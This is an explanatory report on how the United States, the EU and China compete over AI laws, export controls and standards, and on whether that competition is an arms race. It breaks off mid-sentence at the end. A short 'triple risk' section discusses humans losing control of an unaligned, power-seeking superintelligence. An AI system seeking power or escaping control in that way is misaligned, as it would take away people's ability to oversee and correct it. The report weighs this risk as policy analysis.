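# The AI Arms Race and Rival Rules: How the United States, the European Union and China Compete over AI Standards

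## The three powers and the kinds of rules they write

The United States, the European Union and China are the three main powers in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Each wants its own companies to benefit from the technology and wants a say in the rules and technical standards that AI must meet, both at home and in other countries. Their companies and governments compete by spending heavily on chips, data centres and models, while their lawmakers, officials and diplomats write statutes, licences, engineering specifications and summit statements, often taking into account what the other two powers are doing.

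Most of the argument concerns general-purpose models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and can be used for many tasks, including writing, programming and research. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Few companies can build one, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The EU wrote the first comprehensive AI law even though most of the industry is elsewhere.

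### Four kinds of instrument

The documents governments issue about AI differ greatly in force, though newspapers tend to call them all "rules". It helps to ask who can make a company or a government comply with each one, and what happens to those that refuse.

A binding law creates duties that a public authority can enforce with penalties. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Act has come into force in phases since August 2024. Bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish providers for ignoring those duties until 2 August 2026. According to a law firm's guide, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents,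 access a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a problem. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which covers only part of the Act. National authorities police most other AI systems in their own countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Some member states still lacked fully working enforcement bodies when Batista Cabanas and Heinz wrote *AI power play*. The law is hard to undo, though, because amending it requires the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states'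 governments.

An executive order is much easier to undo. It is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. President Donald Trump signed one on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In it, he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Participating developers give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

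The president can enforce such an order against the agencies, whose heads he can dismiss. The June 2026 order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. Section 3(c) bars using it as the basis for a compulsory licence, and section 5(c) prevents anyone from claiming a right under it in court. It also does not bind the next president. Trump's administration revoked a mandatory review requirement from Joe Biden's presidency on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, and the June 2026 order restored something close to it in voluntary form.

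US agencies have more power over companies when those companies need a licence. An export control is a law that forbids sending listed technology abroad without one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has used such controls since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries, and BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's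 H100 chips, a model from 2022.

BIS can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, or penalise an exporter that ships without one. It can also put pressure on operators outside the United States. Under the rule, a data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator in Kuala Lumpur, for example, has a reason to comply because it will want more chips.

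A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage something. For example, two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how staff assess the risks. Companies adopt it by choice. An independent auditor can certify that a company meets the standard and can later withdraw the certificate, but neither ISO nor IEC can fine anyone. The standard becomes legally binding when a contract or statute requires it. A bank can then sue an AI supplier that breaches their contract, or a regulator can act against a company that breaks the law. Governments therefore care about who sits on the committees that draft standards.

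The last kind of rule is the non-binding declaration, which states shared intent but creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. The best-known one on AI is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a summit in England. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the agreement to 1 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as represented, including the United States and China. They resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, but noted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The text provides for no inspector, court or deadline, so if one government ignores it, the others can do little more than complain in public.

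Legal force alone does not determine how much each of the four kinds of rules matters. An AI company may well join a voluntary framework because the government that runs it is also a large customer, and because another office of the same government licenses exports. A binding law can go unenforced if the regulator has no staff. Declarations appeal to governments partly because they are weak, and China and the United States could both sign the Bletchley text without admitting inspectors.

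### What each power brings

The simplest way to measure who builds AI is to count important models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe, one French and one British. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the count is only a rough guide. Still, the gap between Europe and the other two is too wide for the selection method to explain.

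American strength rests on companies and chips. Nvidia, a Californian firm, supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, Stanford HAI estimates. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Yurieva points out in *Who moves next in the global AI race?* that government guidance funds also pay for AI in China, so the comparison probably understates Chinese investment.

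Chips matter for rule-making because the US government can withhold them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, as the most advanced one that China may buy under licence. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own supply. Withholding chips works only while the buyer has no other supplier. The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia designs.

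The EU's strengths are its market and its legislature. A company that wants to reach the EU's 450 million consumers has to follow EU law wherever it is based, and *Triadic Contest* (Cai, 2026) treats this as the Union's main strategic tool. But the EU lacks an AI industry of matching size. According to Batista Cabanas and Heinz, American providers hold around 72% of the European market for cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet), so European firms run much of their AI on machines owned by companies the Commission regulates. This gives the Commission reasons both to regulate those companies and to avoid driving them away, and both motives appear in EU policy.

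China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, so Chinese developers have more places than anyone else to use AI in manufacturing. Chinese models are also close to American ones. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) and CIW both report that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better. That figure predates the April launch of Mythos, a more powerful model from the American developer Anthropic.

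Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight: the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can then run and modify the model. One example is DeepSeek-R1, which briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. Chinese companies gain influence by giving these models away, whereas the US government gains it by deciding who may have scarce chips. Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so it is beyond anyone's control, including the Chinese government's.

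The Chinese state also manages the national programme of technical standards directly, through an agency called the Standardization Administration, while in the United States companies and private associations mostly take the lead. Cai, of Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the Chinese approach "governance-led", the European one "rules-based" and the American one "innovation-first". These labels fit the powers' domestic policies better than their behaviour towards each other. "Innovation-first" fits the order of June 2026 reasonably well, since it leaves the release of new models to the goodwill of their developers, but it fits the chip rule of November poorly, since a foreign data centre may have to ask American officials before it takes on a Chinese customer.

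### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The main events fall within about three years:

- 1 November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, including those of the United States and China, agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow later.
- 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's AI review requirement.
- 23 July 2025: Trump's administration publishes its AI Action Plan, and Trump orders agencies to promote exports of American AI.
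- December 2025: The US State Department launches Pax Silica, a coalition to secure chips, minerals and energy for AI, which the EU joins in June 2026.
- May 2026: Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Beijing; China announces a government dialogue on AI, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to frontier models.
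- 17 July 2026: China announces the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with 29 founding members.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- 26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, both governments announce a channel for AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, on the day the new US chip rule takes effect.

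Politicians describe this competition as a race. In July 2025, Trump said, "America is the country that started the AI race," and promised that it would win, CIO Dive reported. Companies also race for customers, but an arms race, properly defined, is a build-up in which rivals each increase their military power mainly in response to the other. Is the competition over AI an arms race in that sense, or mostly a commercial contest with some military uses?

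A developer that works in all three places has to satisfy three sets of authorities, and Cai expects this to duplicate work and raise costs. One power's rules may also spread to the others, or each power may loosen its own for fear of falling behind.

The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. It is unclear whether an understanding that the two sides describe so differently can restrain either of them, when neither has a way to check on the other.

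## Whether the competition is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses a strict definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace to argue that there is no arms race in AI. Under Wallace's 1979 definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when rivalry between them makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Growth with domestic causes does not count, such as when a government orders more ships to save a shipyard. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, and the foreign and defence policy of each must depend heavily on the other's. The usual examples are Britain and Germany building battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union building nuclear weapons.

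Under this definition, two powers are in an arms race if they are rival states, their build-up has a military purpose, each is reacting mainly to the other, and the pace is abnormal. According to Wallace, military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. A budget growing by 20% a year doubles in under four years, compared with about 16 years at 4.5%. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, though most look for unusually rapid growth.

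### What else people call a race

Much of the competition over AI is commercial. According to *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, profit drives most of the innovation, and revenue and market share are the most reliable signs of who is succeeding. OpenAI and Google, both American, compete for the same subscribers. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but its failure does not make its country easier to attack.

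Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, think AI competition is better described as an innovation race than as an arms race, provided one adds the geopolitics that economists tend to leave out. In an innovation race, competitors for technological leadership also cooperate. In an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss, they argue, whereas both sides can gain from shared research and common standards. Companies and universities develop AI alongside governments, often across borders. Drawing on a study of 34 American, Chinese and EU strategy papers, they add that the three powers want growth and prestige from AI as well as security. The powers mostly treat AI as a technology for the whole economy, although one Chinese document discusses AI weapons such as "killer bees". Like Asaro (2019), in *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?*,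 they object that the arms-race label treats states as if they cared only about security.

Strategy papers are weak evidence about military intentions, because governments write them for the public. The ones Schmid and colleagues cite in their summary also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Other people mean a race to a finish line, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House compared the contest to the space race, which had an obvious end when Americans landed on the Moon. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) replies that military AI has no such end, and that dangerous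 capabilities keep accumulating. That is probably right, but it is a stronger objection to the word "race" than to "arms race", because arms races seldom have a finish line. Britain, for example, could not have won the naval arms race by launching a particular battleship.

### The American case for racing

The Trump administration has made racing its official policy. The White House titled the Action Plan "Winning the Race" and began it by describing AI as a contest for "global dominance". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* replays. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of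 military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

The idea is older than this administration. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior Biden officials privately told Axios reporters they calculated every move to stop China getting ahead.

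Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the first-mover argument in 2024. He argued that AI systems as good as human experts could do AI research themselves. Each generation would help to build a better one, so progress would accelerate, and a lead of a few months could become a lead of many years. The leading country could then use superintelligence to develop weapons that its rival could not match, such as systems that locate the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or an impenetrable missile defence. A government that believed this would badly want to come first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI before authoritarian states do.

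This argument depends almost entirely on the lead growing. Arbel and Tokson expect it to shrink, because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. Companies also copy by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, do remain in few hands for decades, but these depend on factories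 and on skills that engineers learn on the job, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

Leaks matter less if AI can improve itself quickly enough, because a rival four months behind could be unable to catch up by the time it copied anything. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit the leader. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously and think its early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. Even a large technical lead might not win a war. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Nobody can test this in advance, so the first-mover argument remains a bet on how fast AI improves itself and how much military power that yields.

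### The three pairs

The United States and China easily pass the first test, because they are comparable in strength and each plans its defence with the other in mind. Scharre accepted this in 2021 but denied that they were in an arms race.

The competition is only partly military. The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI, and *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, uses the term "arms race" for its spread into command systems and military doctrine. But most of the money is civilian. Private investment in American AI in 2025 was roughly 160 times the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. A general-purpose model is arguably a military asset whoever pays for it, since the same system can write a company's software and search an enemy's for weaknesses. Chatham House (2026) finds that the growth of such dual-use AI is one reason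 more countries want capabilities of their own. But a military use is not enough to make the spread of a technology an arms race, since that definition would also include the spread of electricity.

The United States has reacted to China more than China has reacted to the United States. According to Transformer, American alarm dates from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and successive administrations have justified their policies by pointing to China. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds American policy moving closer to the Chinese model, as the federal government asserts influence over the whole AI stack (chips, data centres, models and applications) to win. It describes China's policy as consistent since 2017. China has responded to American limits on chip sales by trying to make its own chips.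 But a country in an arms race would normally keep revising its plans as its rival moved, and the Chinese plans show less of this than the American ones.

Wallace also excluded growth that comes from domestic pressure, and American companies have applied plenty of it. Transformer reports that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it submitted for the Action Plan. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which was selling AI to the Pentagon, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funds to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such warnings could be true even if the companies profit from them, but the lobbying makes it hard to say how much of the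 American build-up is a reaction to China.

Military AI clearly failed the test of pace in 2021. Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for American military research on AI in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Spending has grown quickly since then. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before adjusting for inflation. That is well above Wallace's threshold, but Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and $1.8 billion is a tiny part of one. Scharre's and Transformer's figures also evidently count different things, because the 2020 estimate is about six times the 2021 request. Both end before Hegseth's order and cover only the United States, while an arms race requires both countries to speed up together. On this evidence, military AI could be in the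 early stages of an arms race, but nobody has shown that it is, and the wider competition over AI is not one.

Neither of the EU's relationships, with the United States or with China, is close to an arms race. Most EU members are US allies in NATO, so the EU and the United States fail the first test. They react to each other on market access, cloud computing and regulation, but neither is building up its forces against the other. The EU and China are rivals in trade and sometimes in diplomacy, but their military aims have little to do with each other, since national governments control Europe's armed forces and are strengthening them mostly with Russia in mind. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) studied how the three powers describe AI in official documents. They expect the contest between the United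 States and China to intensify and see the EU "more as a bystander" that hopes to lead on norms and standards.

Scientists' behaviour fits this picture fairly well. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compared the number of joint papers between pairs of countries with the number expected from each country's overall level of collaboration. American and Chinese researchers worked together less than expected, and the shortfall grew after 2000, although the number of joint papers kept rising. American and Soviet bomb designers could not have collaborated in this way. Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and the Netherlands moved closer to both. The data stop before the chip controls of October 2022, though, and relations have worsened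 since.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American officials often assume that China wants to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls this "the most dangerous fiction" in a book chapter of that name. He writes there, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks American companies are the ones racing to AGI, a view stated in the title of a later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

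China's published plans mostly suggest that it is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its aim is to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Chinese government has also not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

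Rendall and colleagues cautiously reach the same view in October 2026. They write that China does not "yet" appear to be racing, at least in public, and they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips.

Some evidence does suggest an arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that in 2018 Xi ordered China to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country to exploring ways of developing general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders, on security grounds, to avoid travelling to the United States,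 which looks like the beginning of secrecy. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, because they would not mention it.

The more serious difficulty is that lack of ambition and lack of chips are hard to tell apart from outside. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, their restraint might end when the shortage does. Chan, Ng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a good case about what China is doing now, but their evidence is a much weaker guide to what it would do with many more chips.

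China appears to be close behind the United States on Arena, where Stanford HAI reported an American lead of 2.7% for March 2026. But Treasury Secretary Bessent says in a clip replayed by Brookings that China is "trailing substantially". Both could be true, because Arena measures which answers people like, and two models that users like about equally may differ a good deal in their ability to break into a computer network or run a long research project. A Lowy Institute commentary describes Chinese developers as in dogged pursuit, at a varying distance, and predicts that they will follow soon after if an American company reaches superintelligence.

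### How the label could make itself true

Talk of an arms race might start one, even if none exists now. The mechanism is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because it can deter an attack. It causes trouble when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off than if neither had acted.

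Scharre, who rejects the arms-race label, thinks military AI already presents this dilemma. Suppose one army lets machines choose targets because they decide faster than people do. Its opponent may feel obliged to do the same, even if the machines decide badly, and eventually battles move too quickly for either government to stop them. This can happen even if neither army's budget grows abnormally. Trump and Xi's reported understanding on human control over military AI addresses this danger.

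Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor creates a security dilemma. An American president announces a race for dominance, and officials pay for data centres and restrict chip sales. Chinese planners who had mainly wanted better factories suspect that the United States means to coerce them, so they spend more on military AI and on their own chips. American officials then point to that spending as proof that they were right. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) shares the worry and, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, says that the accuracy of the framing matters less than its power to fulfil itself.

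The American half of this loop is easy to document. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer. The Chinese half is harder, and the evidence here is a single remark. Sacks, who was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, heard a Chinese participant at a meeting complain that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. China's drive to make its own chips also looks like a response to the export controls themselves, which would have hurt China however they were described. And if AI does give armies a large advantage, generals will notice whether or not anyone calls the competition an arms race. The label probably makes rivalry worse, particularly by discouraging officials on both sides from proposing restraint, but dropping it would leave most of the causes in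 place.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to the risks of losing, provoking a war, and losing control of the technology.

At most one side can win an AI race, and it might not be the United States. This alone is a weak argument against racing, because a country that stays out can also lose. The argument is stronger if China is not yet racing, because the United States would then be drawing China into a race that the United States might lose.

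War could start in several ways. Governments in a hurry might let machines make more decisions, perhaps even about nuclear weapons, and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could enter a confrontation believing it was stronger. A state might also attack first if it saw that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Taiwan adds to these risks because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status.

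Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the main reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a data centre. They reply that American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Fear of a first strike could also make both sides quick to fire, even if Fearon is right that the strike would fail.

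The third danger is that humans could lose control of a superintelligence, which has no parallel in earlier arms races because battleships and missiles had no goals of their own. If developers cannot reliably align such a system, this could happen whichever country built it, and a race would leave less time to solve the problem and more temptation to skip safety work. The likelihood is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define something that is by hypothesis beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real threat.

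Aschenbrenner argued that the danger is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety, whereas a country level with its rival cannot. This is a good point, but it assumes that China would not respond as the United States pulled ahead, and that the Americans would slow down when they had the most to lose by it. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The voluntary framework of June 2026 is at most a partial exception, since it selects models for their cyber capabilities.

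*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive, as supporters of racing assume, then China would have every reason to stop the United States by force before it finished. The paper therefore describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only for fear that the other will not. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises to hold back are worthless without enforcement. Which dilemma Washington and Beijing face depends on whether their leaders believe that winning could destroy them. Hegseth's order suggests that at least one senior official does not believe this.

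Some steps would make sense in either case. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues likewise want governments to share methods of aligning AI, since no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

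## The argument that racing weakens safety rules

A government that believes it is in a race may treat its own safety rules as a handicap, whether or not the race is real. If its rivals do the same, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety rules for fear of losing ground to those with laxer ones. American politicians often argue for lighter rules in these terms. Announcing a hearing on AI in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri quotes this as an example of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri thinks the idea fails even if national security is all that matters.

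### The case for loosening the rules

Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A country that gets ahead in AI can stay ahead for a long time.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to affect who gets ahead.
3. Being ahead adds more to a country's security than the missing rules take away.
4. So a country competing for frontier AI should loosen or postpone its safety rules until its lead is secure.

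Abiri examines the first three assumptions under the names "durable lead", "low drag" and "net security benefit". "Low drag" is a confusing name, because the assumption is that rules cause a lot of drag. The conclusion needs all three, although a supporter could rely on a weaker version of the first, since even a short lead might be enough if it came at a decisive moment.

Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead in AI lasts. The main evidence is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Arena shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. The cost of running a model also fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words) in about two years, which helps latecomers. Supporters of racing reply that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and that export controls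 keep the best chips from China. The lead was 2.7% in March 2026, which suggests that the gap has at least stopped closing.

A short lead can last, because American companies can stay four months ahead even if rivals copy each advance within four months. A lead of a few months is worth less than one of several years, but it is also much easier to lose. A rule that delayed every new model by six months would eliminate it. The faster AI spreads, the more the argument depends on whether rules cause delays that long.

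The best case that rules slow developers comes from companies' own accounts of the burden of compliance. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to a year's work by 355 engineers. Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the same law required. ITIF argues that American companies bear such burdens in allied countries while their Chinese competitors face nothing comparable at home.

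But the Digital Markets Act is a competition law for very large platforms, so the hours Meta spent complying with it are weak evidence of the burden of AI safety rules. Microsoft's delay kept a product from European customers but did not stop its researchers from working on the next one. The claim about China is also doubtful. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments of public chatbots, and according to Abiri the assessment held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. This weakens ITIF's comparison, but a delay that long also weakens Abiri's case.

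The rules may affect smaller companies more. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply, and 60% had not. The figures probably come from surveys commissioned by The App Association, an industry group that campaigns against Europe's approach. Small companies mostly build products on other companies' models, so the survey is better evidence of how fast AI spreads through Europe than of who develops the most advanced models.

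The broadest study, Tomić and Dragičević's *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (2026), found that EU patenting did not fall after the data protection law GDPR, the Green Deal or the AI Act. It compared the EU with the United States before and after each set of rules, using records of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. In AI, EU patenting did better than American patenting. EU patents in privacy technology fell relative to those of other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. In a separate analysis, the strictness of regulation accounted for only about 2% of the gap between EU and American spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the rest to structural factors such as shallow capital markets and the mix of industries.

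These results count against the idea that regulation explains Europe's weakness in technology. They are less informative about frontier AI. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they could have affected most of the patents only if developers anticipated them. AI developers also keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, and a patent count leaves out start-ups that were never launched. The EU was spending heavily on chips and AI research in the same years, which may have hidden some of the harm from the rules.

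Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies test new products, and cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But both examples compare a slow regulator with a faster one, so neither shows that companies innovate faster with a regulator than without one. They do show that the design of regulation matters. Abiri accepts this and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

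How governments change their rules also matters. According to Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, there is stronger evidence that uncertainty about the rules hurts companies than that the rules themselves do. A government that keeps revoking or postponing rules to help its companies could therefore slow them down. Rules can also be too hard to change. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports research that found the EU's framework so cumbersome that officials struggle to adjust it to new evidence, whereas American states can try out rules and copy what works.

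The second premise is true of some badly designed rules and some products. Nobody has shown that it is true of frontier safety rules, partly because neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get a licence before training a model, which is the rule that would probably slow them most.

The premise that speed makes a country safer draws on an old idea in the study of war. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a much stronger state seldom has to fight, because weaker states would be foolish to attack it. Abiri replies that a dangerous AI system can harm the country that built it. In the near term, Abiri worries about disinformation and hacking. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. Later dangers include help with making biological weapons and, eventually, loss of control over AI systems.

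Some safeguards work but need a rule to make companies adopt them. OpenAI reported that its detector recognised over 95% of images from its own generator, even after cropping or compression. Developers promised such features voluntarily, but Abiri finds that few have introduced them on a large scale. But an American labelling rule does not bind a foreign intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. National rules do more to prevent accidents, and misuse of models that stay under a company's control, than to stop determined foreign enemies.

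The Trump administration has not fully accepted the third premise. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order of June 2026 was an attempt to strengthen American cyber defences after models such as Mythos exposed alarming weaknesses. Although the administration was committed to winning the race, it still wanted an early look at new models. Whether speed or caution is safer evidently depends on the danger and the length of the delay, both of which are missing from the general argument for loosening rules.

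### A model of the race to the bottom

If Abiri were entirely right about drag, there would be little reason to fear a race to the bottom, since nobody would gain speed by cutting safety. The best-known model of such a race starts from the opposite assumption. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

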